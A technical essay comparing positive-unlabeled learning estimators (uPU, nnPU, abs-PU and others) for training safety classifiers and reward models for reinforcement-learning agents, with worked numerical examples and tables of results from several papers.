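If the labelled class is "safe", an agent that can act only when the classifier outputs "safe" will stand still. If the classifier instead subtracts a penalty from the reward, the penalty is the same in every new state, so it no longer steers the agent away from danger. The agent may also learn to end episodes early.

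If the labelled class is "unsafe", the agent behaves normally until it has an accident. The classifier's 95% accuracy gives no warning.

Incomplete labels have the same effect even when the classifier doesn't memorise. The best uPU classifier still assigns D = 0 to any kind of state that never occurs among the labelled examples, so it treats an unrecorded danger as safe. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which learns from examples of undesirable behaviour.

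Representative safe examples can also be hard to get. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) deals with false alarms from a monitor of AI agents. Its labelled examples are verified-safe runs that did not trigger an alarm, and its unlabeled examples are runs that did. Safe runs that trigger an alarm probably look more dangerous than those that don't. If so, the labelled examples are not representative of all safe runs, and uPU and nnPU require them to be.

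### The estimators with unsafe examples

Let +1 now mean "unsafe" and −1 "safe". The output g(s) is then positive for "unsafe", D(s) estimates the probability of danger, and η is the share of unsafe states in the buffer. The formulas keep their form, so nnPU is still

$$\widehat{R}_{\text{nnPU}}(g) = \eta\,\widehat{R}_p^+(g) + \max\left\{0,\; \widehat{R}_u^-(g) - \eta\,\widehat{R}_p^-(g)\right\},$$

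and uPU is the same without the maximum. Here $\widehat{R}_p^+$ is the average loss of calling the labelled unsafe examples unsafe, $\widehat{R}_p^-$ is the average loss of calling them safe, and $\widehat{R}_u^-$ is the average loss of calling the rollouts safe.

When dangerous examples are the labelled class, the term $\eta\widehat{R}_p^+$ estimates missed dangers directly from them, and the negative-class term estimates false alarms by subtraction. Labelling safe examples instead reverses this, so the estimate of missed dangers, the more serious error, comes from the negative-class term, which is noisier and which nnPU clips.

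### When η is wrong

If the engineer enters η̂ when the true share is η, uPU with unlimited data and the logistic loss multiplies the true probability of the labelled class by η̂/η, up to a maximum of 1. A wrong η̂ therefore has the same effect as shifting the cut-off. If the labelled class is "unsafe" and η̂ is twice η, a state with a 30% chance of being unsafe gets D = 0.6 and counts as unsafe.

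A wrong η also moves the balance point of nnPU, where the share of rollouts classified as positive equals η̂. The table assumes that 5% of rollout states are unsafe. Its last column also assumes that β is 0, that the classifier classifies every labelled example correctly, and that its only errors are those caused by the wrong η.

| Labelled class | True η | η entered | uPU flags a state when the chance of danger exceeds | Errors under nnPU |
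|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.05 | 0.03 | 83% | misses up to 40% of dangers |
| Unsafe | 0.05 | 0.10 | 25% | flags about 5% of safe states |
| Safe | 0.95 | 0.97 | 51% | misses about 40% of dangers |
| Safe | 0.95 | 0.90 | 47% | flags up to 5% of safe states |

Setting η to 0.97 instead of 0.95 is enough to make nnPU pass two in five dangerous states as safe. Errors of this size are likely, because if a person labels 200 independent rollout states to estimate a share of 5%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

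An engineer who prefers false alarms to missed unsafe content should enter a high η when the labelled class is "unsafe" and a low one when it is "safe". A high η also triggers the reversed step earlier, which limits memorising, whereas a low η delays that step, so a classifier trained with labelled safe examples may raise even more false alarms.

### Predicting risky decisions

*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* uses the non-negative loss with unsafe examples as the labelled class. Its method, Safe Skill Planning (SSkP), compresses sequences of 10 actions into short codes called skills, then trains a risk predictor on logged demonstrations. SSkP labels a pair of state and skill unsafe if a safety violation follows within 10 steps. It leaves all other pairs unlabeled rather than labelling them safe, because a decision can bring a robot close to a fall without causing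 one in that time.

The predictor is trained to minimise the nnPU risk with the logistic loss. The paper's formula has −β instead of 0 inside the maximum. The paper calls the tolerance β a slack variable and sets it to 0 in the experiments. It gives no value for η and doesn't mention a reversed gradient step, so the method may use plain clamping.

The labelling rule fits the theory poorly. The labelled pairs come just before a violation, while any dangerous pairs left in the unlabeled set are further from one, so the labelled pairs don't represent all dangerous pairs. If "unsafe" meant only "followed by a violation within 10 steps", the unlabeled set would contain no unsafe pairs and η would be 0. In practice, η is a judgement about how many of the remaining decisions are too risky.

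When the agent acts, a planner uses the predictor to choose a skill:

1. Draw 512 candidate skills from a normal distribution, which starts from the agent's current policy.
2. Keep the 64 with the lowest predicted risk.
3. Fit a new normal distribution to those 64.
4. After six rounds, draw the skill to use from the final distribution.

This search favours candidates with low predicted risk, including dangerous ones that the predictor misses. If 5 of the 512 candidates are dangerous but receive the lowest risk scores, their share rises from 1% to 8% in one round. SSkP partly corrects such mistakes by training the predictor further as the agent acts. It adds the decisions that led to a violation to the labelled set, so a new danger becomes a training example only after an accident.

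The researchers tested SSkP on four simulated robots, where falling over or hitting the head on the ground counted as a violation and ended the episode. The table gives the reward per time step divided by the total number of violations, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over three runs. The other three columns show results for earlier safe reinforcement learning methods.

| Robot | SSkP | Recovery RL | CPQ | SMBPO |
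|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 | 13.12 | 11.80 | 28.68 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 | 146.30 | 92.25 | 147.00 |
| Hopper | 8.86 | 7.10 | 6.21 | 5.74 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

SSkP had the highest ratio on three robots, though its lead on the humanoid is negligible. A method can raise this ratio by earning more reward without reducing violations. On the cheetah, hopper and humanoid, the paper describes SSkP's number of violations as comparable to the next-best method's, excluding CPQ, which had few violations but hardly learned the tasks. Much of SSkP's advantage on these robots therefore probably came from higher reward.

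Removing the predictor and the planner together made performance much worse on the ant and the hopper. A learned risk predictor therefore helped, but the experiments include no version with uPU or an ordinary classifier, so they don't show what the non-negative loss contributed.

### An unclipped baseline for safe imitation

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) studies how to imitate only the safe part of a fixed log. The data were 50 labelled trajectories with high reward and high safety cost, and 200 unlabeled trajectories of mixed high-cost and low-cost behaviour. One baseline, DWBC-NU, adapts discriminator-weighted cloning to use labelled unsafe behaviour, which the paper calls negative-unlabeled learning. Its classifier D minimises uPU with the logistic loss, η = 0.5 and no clipping. The policy then copies each logged action with weight 1−D.

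If the classifier memorises the 50 labelled trajectories, D is close to 0 throughout the log, so every weight is close to 1. DWBC-NU then incurs about as much cost as cloning the whole log.

The table gives the average safety cost per episode minus that of a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. Lower values are safer, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Task | Cloning the log | DWBC-NU | SafeMIL |
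|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 ± 4.4 | 18.9 ± 9.9 | 1.2 ± 1.4 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 ± 27.1 | 118.4 ± 31.6 | 10.2 ± 3.1 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 ± 6.3 | 44.6 ± 6.0 | 0.9 ± 0.7 |
| Circling within boundaries | 83.4 ± 8.8 | 84.7 ± 7.8 | 39.2 ± 6.4 |
| Reaching goals | 10.3 ± 1.8 | 15.1 ± 2.6 | 5.6 ± 1.8 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 ± 10.8 | −15.4 ± 6.4 | −10.3 ± 2.5 |

DWBC-NU had a higher average cost than plain cloning on five of the six tasks, although the intervals overlap on all but the goal task. A memorising classifier would produce roughly this pattern, but the results don't prove that the classifier memorised, because Burnwal and colleagues don't report its outputs.

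Another possible explanation is that every action in a high-cost trajectory carries the unsafe label, including the harmless ones. With η = 0.5, even the ideal uPU classifier gives D = 0.5 to an action that is equally common in labelled and unlabeled trajectories. A clipped version of the baseline would have helped separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

During training, SafeMIL compares groups of 128 short trajectory segments instead of classifying single actions. It trains a cost model to give a labelled group a higher total cost than an unlabeled group. The method requires no η, and it made the policy much safer on the three speed-limit tasks.

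*OSIL* tests the same unclipped baseline, again with η = 0.5, on logs that contain every level of safety cost. The labelled trajectories also remain in the unlabeled log, so the same states push D up as labelled examples and down as unlabeled ones. The loss can still fall without limit if D memorises the labelled trajectories, because each has much more weight as a labelled example than as an unlabeled one. The log for the circling task has 673 trajectories, 50 of them labelled. If all are equally long, raising the output by 1 on one labelled trajectory lowers the labelled part of the loss by 0.5/50 = 0.01 and raises the unlabeled part by at most 1/673, or about 0.0015.

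Burnwal and colleagues also reduced the labelled set for this task from 50 trajectories to 20, 10 and 5. Safe behaviour became harder to learn with their method and with all the baselines, which they attribute to the smaller range of dangers in the labelled set.

### Learning constraints without either estimator

Two papers from 2024 label safe behaviour and use neither uPU nor nnPU. Both start from a known reward, such as reaching a target quickly, and demonstrations that obey an unknown constraint, such as a region the robot must not enter. They train a policy on the reward. If the policy gets more reward than the demonstrator did, it probably broke the constraint somewhere, but nobody knows in which state, so the policy's states are unlabeled.

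Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, train an ordinary classifier to separate demonstrated states from the policy's states, then lower its cut-off. They chose this approach because it is simple and works with many kinds of model, including neural networks. If the labelled examples are a random sample containing a share f of all safe examples, the correct cut-off is 0.5f instead of 0.5.

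In practice they tuned the cut-off by hand and used 0.2 or 0.3. With an ideal classifier, a cut-off of 0.5 forbids every state that the policy visits more often than the demonstrator does, while a cut-off of 0.2 forbids only those it visits more than four times as often. Some of their classifiers had a single layer of 4 hidden units, so they could hardly memorise individual states.

Their paper also gives an example of a timid agent, from a rerun of an earlier experiment in which a simulated cheetah had to run without entering a forbidden region. An ordinary classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 gave outputs near 0.5 in states that both the demonstrator and the agent visited, so the agent kept receiving penalties for safe behaviour. The penalty weight kept rising, and the agent earned less reward than one trained with a competing method, although both methods had learned the constraint about equally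 well. With a cut-off of 0.2, the agent's reward eventually matched that of the competing method.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, drop the assumption that the labelled examples are a random sample. It would require the policy and the demonstrator to visit safe states in similar proportions, which they consider unrealistic in many environments. uPU and nnPU depend on the same assumption. Their two-step method requires only that every state is either safe or unsafe:

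1. Measure the distance from each of the policy's states to the nearest demonstrated states, and mark those beyond a threshold as reliably unsafe.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on the demonstrated states and the reliably unsafe ones, including those from earlier rounds.

The policy then trains under the learned constraint and produces new states for the next round. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target without hitting tall cylinders, the classifier identified 94% of the forbidden region, and the resulting policy broke the true constraint in 0.5% of steps. But only 48% of what the classifier marked as forbidden was truly forbidden. The method therefore tends to forbid too much, as expected when safe examples are the labelled class.

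The distance threshold plays much the same role as η. Lowering it forbids more states, and at zero the method treats nearly every state outside the demonstrations as unsafe, as a memorising classifier does. For a robot with 18 state variables, Peng and Billard set the threshold by guessing that about 80% of the unconstrained policy's states were unsafe, which amounts to guessing that η is 0.2.

Neither paper tests uPU or nnPU. The SSkP, *SafeMIL* and *OSIL* papers don't compare the two estimators, and their evidence comes from robots and simulated agents. *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) adapts nnPU to texts of different lengths, arguing that the standard loss may not be effective for them. Its task is to detect machine-written text, so it provides no evidence about filters for harmful content.

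### When one error costs more

The zero-one risk counts a missed danger and a false alarm equally, so it can favour a useless classifier. Suppose that 5% of states are unsafe. A classifier that catches 90% of unsafe states and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe states has a risk of 0.005 + 0.0475 = 0.0525. A classifier that calls every state safe has a slightly lower risk of 0.05.

If a missed danger costs k = 100 times as much as a false alarm, the comparison changes.

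| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Cost with k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls everything safe | 0.05 | 5.00 |
| Calls everything unsafe | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Catches 90%, with 5% false alarms | 0.0525 | 0.55 |

With these costs, the classifier should flag any state whose chance of being unsafe exceeds 1/(1+k), or about 1%.

The effect of k on the estimators depends on the labelled class. With unsafe examples, k multiplies the labelled term and leaves the negative-class term alone:

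$$k\,\eta\,\widehat{R}_p^+ + \max\left\{0,\; \widehat{R}_u^- - \eta\,\widehat{R}_p^-\right\}.$$

With safe examples, the negative-class term measures missed dangers, so k multiplies that term:

$$\eta\,\widehat{R}_p^+ + k\,\max\left\{0,\; \widehat{R}_u^- - \eta\,\widehat{R}_p^-\right\}.$$

Clipping at zero still starts at the same point, but k magnifies the noise and the clipping bias. Without clipping, the memorising classifier's estimate under the zero-one loss is −kη, or −95 here. If a program multiplies the term by k before comparing it with −β, the reversed step starts when the original term falls below −β/k, so a positive tolerance β must be k times larger to have the same effect.

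The extra noise can make the estimate useless. Suppose we use uPU with 50 labelled examples and unlimited rollouts to estimate the risk of the classifier that catches 90% of dangers. The true risk is 0.55, and the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.21 if the labelled examples are unsafe and about 3.0 if they are safe. Matching the precision of 50 unsafe examples would take about 9,500 safe ones.

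Errors in η also matter more. For a loss that satisfies the symmetric condition, uPU with safe examples gives false alarms an effective weight of (1+k)η̂ − kη. With k = 100 and a true η of 0.95, an estimate η̂ of 0.94 makes this weight negative, so a classifier that rejects everything has a lower estimated risk than a perfect one. Clipping doesn't help, because the negative-class term is non-negative for both classifiers.

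When the labelled examples are unsafe, the weight on missed unsafe cases is (1+k)η̂ − η, where k is the cost weight and η̂ is the value entered for the true η. Setting η̂ to half of η reduces this weight to zero when k = 1, but only halves it when k = 100. A large k therefore makes the estimator less sensitive to an underestimate of η if the labelled class is "unsafe", and much more sensitive if it is "safe".

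No value of the cost weight k prevents a classifier from memorising the unsafe training examples. A classifier that has done so makes no mistakes on those examples, so k multiplies an error of zero. Under the zero-one loss, its estimated risk on the training data is −0.05 with uPU and 0 with nnPU for any k, while its true cost at k = 100 is 5. An engineer can detect memorisation by holding some unsafe examples out of training and checking whether the classifier flags them.

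## Other ways to stop the overfitting

The nnPU formula doesn't penalise memorising, so in the small example with 4 expert states, 10 rollouts and η = 0.4, the memorising classifier and the correct one both score 0. Several later papers propose losses that give the two different scores or that work better when positives are rare. An engineer can also keep uPU and restrict the network.

The experiments below classify images, newsgroup posts and tables of numbers, and one study steers an image generator. None of them trains an agent on a classifier's score, so they don't show whether any of the gains carry over to learned rewards.

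### The absolute value

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* replaces the maximum in nnPU with an absolute value and calls the result abs-PU:

$$\widehat{R}_{\text{abs}}(g) = \eta\,\widehat{R}_p^+(g) + \left|\widehat{R}_u^-(g) - \eta\,\widehat{R}_p^-(g)\right|.$$

A negative-class term of −0.4 counts as 0.4 instead of 0. In the small example, the memorising classifier therefore gets an estimate of 0.4, which is its true risk. Ties remain, because any classifier that accepts all 4 experts and exactly 4 rollouts still scores 0. There are 210 of these, whereas 386 classifiers score 0 under nnPU.

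While the negative-class term is positive, uPU, nnPU and abs-PU have the same gradient. When that term is negative, abs-PU raises it, as nnPU's reversed step does, but also keeps training on the expert term $\eta\widehat{R}_p^+$. With γ = 1, both methods raise the rollout outputs by the same amount, so their updates differ only on expert states. For the earlier network with the logistic loss and outputs of +2 on experts and −2 on rollouts, the reversed step lowers each expert output by 0.088 per unit of step size, and abs-PU lowers it by 0.076.

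The difference is larger with the sigmoid loss. Its values for the two labels add up to 1, so when the term inside the absolute value is negative, the abs-PU estimate simplifies to $\eta - \widehat{R}_u^-$, which doesn't depend on the expert states. An abs-PU step then only raises the rollouts' scores, while a reversed step also lowers the experts' scores.

abs-PU needs no γ and no special training loop. As a score for a fixed classifier, it has exactly twice the upward bias of nnPU. In the earlier example with 10 held-out experts, the bias is 0.022 instead of 0.011, but the root-mean-square error falls from 0.139 to 0.127.

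The paper compared the two corrections within its own methods, which handle labelled positives that don't represent the target class. In 72 comparisons on MNIST, 20News and CIFAR-10, the absolute value gave a lower error rate in 37, the same rate in 26 and a higher rate in 9. Its error rate ranged from 0.6 points lower to 0.2 points higher than the other correction's.

### Failures that escape the penalty

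*Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) argues that uPU and nnPU penalise negatives too weakly. A network can lower the negative-class term by raising the subtracted loss on expert data instead of lowering the loss on rollouts.

This objection is serious for the logistic loss, which has no upper limit. Suppose a network outputs +5 on the expert states and +1 on all 10 rollouts. It classifies every failure as a success, so its error rate is 0.6. But the rollout average is 1.31 and the subtracted term is 2.00, so nnPU clips the difference to 0 and the estimate is only 0.003. With the sigmoid loss, the two terms are 0.73 and 0.40, so nnPU keeps the full difference of 0.33.

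Their remedy, the collective loss, charges −ln D(s) for each expert state but gives all the rollouts in a minibatch one joint loss:

$$-\ln\left(1 - \left|\bar{D} - \eta\right|\right),$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average of D over those rollouts. This loss is zero when the average equals η. If the network starts to memorise and the average drops below η, the gradient raises the rollout outputs again.

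However, the average doesn't constrain individual rollouts. A network that classifies the training experts as experts and outputs D = 0.4 on every rollout has almost no loss, but an agent would get the same reward everywhere. Minibatch noise also makes this network's loss slightly lower than the correct classifier's. With 100 rollouts per minibatch, the correct classifier's average typically differs from η by about 0.04, while the constant output always matches it.

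To test the loss, Xie and colleagues mixed a share r of the positives with all the negatives to form the unlabeled set, and labeled the remaining positives. The table gives test accuracy for r = 40%, averaged over five runs. USPS is a small set of handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | uPU | nnPU | Collective loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
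| USPS | 93.6% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| SVHN | 90.3% | 89.5% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 81.8% | 84.5% |
| 20News | 85.7% | 84.1% | 85.9% |

The collective loss beat nnPU on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 to 4.1 points across the four values of r. Its largest gain over nnPU was 9.3 points, on 20News at r = 20%, but uPU scored the same there. The loss uses the share η as its target, so it is sensitive to errors in η. Setting η 10% too high lowered the score by up to 3.7 points when 80% of the positives were unlabeled.

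### Building the share into the risk

The estimator from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, is meant to replace what they call "ad-hoc truncation". With a symmetric loss, a perfect classifier has a known average loss on any dataset whose share of positives is known. Their stabilised risk penalises the distance from those known values. For datasets s with weights $w_s$ and shares of positives $\eta_s$, it is

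$$\sum_s w_s\left(\left|\widehat{R}_s^+ - (1-\eta_s)\right| + \left|\widehat{R}_s^- - \eta_s\right|\right).$$

The share is 1 for the expert set and η for the buffer. The two distances within each dataset are equal, because the losses for the two labels add up to 1, so the formula reduces to

$$2w_p\,\widehat{R}_p^+ + 2w_u\left|\widehat{R}_u^- - \eta\right|.$$

With the sigmoid loss, $\widehat{R}_u^-$ is the average of D over the rollouts, so the stabilised risk penalises the same distance as the collective loss. It doesn't rule out a constant output of η either.

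The methods differ in what a training step does once the network starts to memorise. The table assumes that every method except the collective loss uses the sigmoid loss, and that each output can change independently.

| Method | Expert outputs | Rollout outputs |
|---|---|---|
| uPU | up | down |
| nnPU, clamped | up | no change |
| nnPU, reversed step | down | up |
| abs-PU | no change | up |
| Collective loss and stabilised risk | up | up |

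Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 images per dataset, with a 0.1 share of positives. These are the accuracies over five runs. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Dataset | nnPU | abs-PU | Stabilised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.8% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.5% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
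| SVHN | 87.0% | 84.1% | 91.0% |
| KMNIST | 87.2% | 87.7% | 89.6% |

The paper's method is slightly behind nnPU on CIFAR-10, although the paper describes it as outperforming nnPU. The largest gain, 4.0 points on SVHN, is about as large as nnPU's standard deviation between runs. The 2.4-point gain on KMNIST is more convincing because the standard deviations there are below 1. abs-PU does better than nnPU on three datasets and worse on two.

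Without the absolute values, accuracy fell to about 50% on every dataset. The paper takes this as evidence that the absolute values are necessary, but with a symmetric loss, the formula without them is always zero, so the network would have nothing to learn from. An accuracy of 50% also suggests that half of the test images were positive. If so, the test put nnPU at a disadvantage, because nnPU with η = 0.1 minimises errors for a mixture with far fewer positives.

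### Rare positives

At the start of an agent's training, nearly every rollout is a failure. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* argues that the unlabeled examples then dominate the loss and that the network neglects the positives that are hard to recognise. It keeps nnPU's maximum and reversed step but replaces the loss inside them with the focal loss:

$$\ell(s,+1) = -(1-D)^{\kappa}\log D, \qquad \ell(s,-1) = -D^{\kappa}\log(1-D).$$

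The paper uses κ = 3, and κ = 0 gives the logistic loss. The extra factor in the focal loss shrinks the loss on examples that the classifier already gets right. Suppose a classifier outputs D = 0.1 on 99 failures and 1 success. Under the logistic loss, the failures contribute 10.4 in total and the success contributes 2.3. Under the focal loss at κ = 3, these contributions fall to 0.01 and 1.7.

When the negative-class term turns negative, training works as in nnPU. The printed algorithm omits the minus sign in the reversed step, although the text correctly describes it as gradient ascent.

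The experiments used 14 tabular datasets in which 1% to 14% of the examples were positive. The classifiers were boosted trees, which add decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to the share of positives for a random one.

| Share of positives labelled | uPU | nnPU | nnPU with focal loss |
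|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

With five-layer perceptrons, all three methods scored between 0.12 and 0.14, and the focal loss gained only 0.01 over nnPU. The large gain therefore comes from trees on tabular data, which are very different from networks that process camera images.

In a second test, positives that resembled negatives were less likely to be labelled, as happens when demonstrators show only easy successes. With a quarter of the positives labelled, nnPU scored 0.40 and nnPU with the focal loss scored 0.50. The paper also proves that unrepresentative labels generally bias the estimate whatever loss is used, so the focal loss doesn't correct for a set of expert examples that leaves out the harder successes.

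The paper acknowledges that the focal loss can make a classifier over- or under-confident. This does little harm to a ranking, but it would change a reward computed from D, or which examples pass a cut-off such as D > 0.85.

### Keeping uPU and restricting the network

An engineer could restrict the network instead of changing the estimator, because a network that can't single out the expert states can't drive the uPU risk far below zero. In the earlier experiments, a linear model prevented memorising but a bounded loss alone didn't. ORIL combined uPU with augmentation and a split log.

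Early stopping is another option, since uPU fell behind PN learning only later in training when classifying digits as even or odd. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy after 200 passes through the data, so early stopping might have narrowed the gap they found between corrected and uncorrected networks.

*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Takagi and Sugiyama, 2026) combines uPU with small models to steer an image generator away from unwanted content. Examples of that content are the positives, and the generator's own samples are the unlabeled data. A three-dimensional test problem with 1,024 samples used a kernel classifier, which scores a point by its similarity to the training points. The average probability that a generated sample was unwanted fell from 25% to 1.2%, the same as for a sampler that knew the true distribution.

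With 200 reference images and 128 generated ones, they replaced uPU with ordinary classification, even though their classifier was only a linear model on fixed image features. They say they did this because the samples were small, and add that few of the generated images were still unwanted, so treating every generated image as a negative was nearly correct.

In a third test, Takagi and Sugiyama used uPU unchanged to avoid Van Gogh's style. The positives and the unlabeled examples came from the same generated images under two prompts, so they differed mainly in style. Takagi and Sugiyama attribute the stable fit to this contrast. For a robot, the same idea would mean recording demonstrations with the same camera, lighting and objects as the rollouts.

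The size of nnPU's advantage over a well-regularised uPU probably depends on the number of labels. With 1,000 labelled positives, Wilton and colleagues found nnPU ahead by 37 points on MNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues used the same network for both estimators and found uPU ahead in 16 of 20 settings, usually by two points or less. Three of the four exceptions were on USPS, their smallest dataset. On CIFAR-10, they had between 6,000 and 24,000 labelled positives. In the boosted trees above, nnPU's lead over uPU shrank from 0.06 to 0.02 as the labelled share rose from 25% to 75%.

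These comparisons also differ in networks and training, which can matter as much as the estimator. Xie and colleagues measured 82.6% for nnPU on CIFAR-10 at r = 30%, and they point out that another paper reported at most 77.1%. Regularisation could probably recover much of the 37 points on MNIST, because most of that gap comes from memorising. Some of nnPU's advantage would probably remain with only 50 demonstrations, since dropout and weight decay reduced the overfitting in Lu and colleagues' experiments but didn't eliminate it.

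### Tuning without labelled failures

A fair comparison has to choose the stopping point, the network size and the other settings for each method without labelled failures. Wang and colleagues, in their 2025 benchmark of positive-unlabeled algorithms, criticise earlier papers for tuning on validation sets that contain labelled negatives. They recommend two criteria that use only held-out positives and unlabeled examples:

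- Proxy accuracy is 2η times the share of held-out experts that the classifier accepts, plus the share of held-out rollouts that it rejects.
- Proxy AUC is the probability that a random held-out expert state scores higher than a random held-out rollout, with ties counting half. It doesn't require η.

On average, proxy accuracy equals the true accuracy plus η, so choosing the classifier with the highest proxy accuracy is the same as choosing the one with the lowest uPU estimate under the zero-one loss. An engineer who trains with nnPU can therefore still use uPU to choose between networks. In the earlier example, proxy accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.06 with 50 held-out experts. Most of the gains in this section are smaller than that, although some of the error cancels when two classifiers are compared on the same held-out data.

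No algorithm in the benchmark, including uPU and nnPU, was best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple methods performed well. The best criterion for tuning depended on the measure used for testing. Wang and colleagues conclude that users should choose an algorithm case by case.

They also found that many earlier comparisons took the labelled positives out of the unlabeled set, as Xie and colleagues did, which is unfair to methods such as uPU. If c is the fraction of positives with a label and η the share of positives before their removal, the corrected risk is

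$$R(g) = \eta\left[R_p^+(g) - (1-c)\,R_p^-(g)\right] + (1-c\eta)\,\bar{R}_u^-(g),$$

where $\bar{R}_u^-$ is the average loss of calling the remaining unlabeled examples negative. With η = 0.4 and c = 0.5, the weight of the subtracted loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

Both tuning criteria can select a bad reward classifier if the demonstrations share an irrelevant feature. With η = 0.4, a classifier that recognises success perfectly has an expected proxy accuracy of 1.4 and a proxy AUC of at most 0.8. A classifier that only recognises the lighting in the demonstrations could score 1.8 and 1.0, so both criteria would select it instead. With enough held-out data and the right η, a proxy accuracy clearly above 1 + η or a proxy AUC clearly above 1 − η/2 is a sign that the classifier is separating the expert from the agent.
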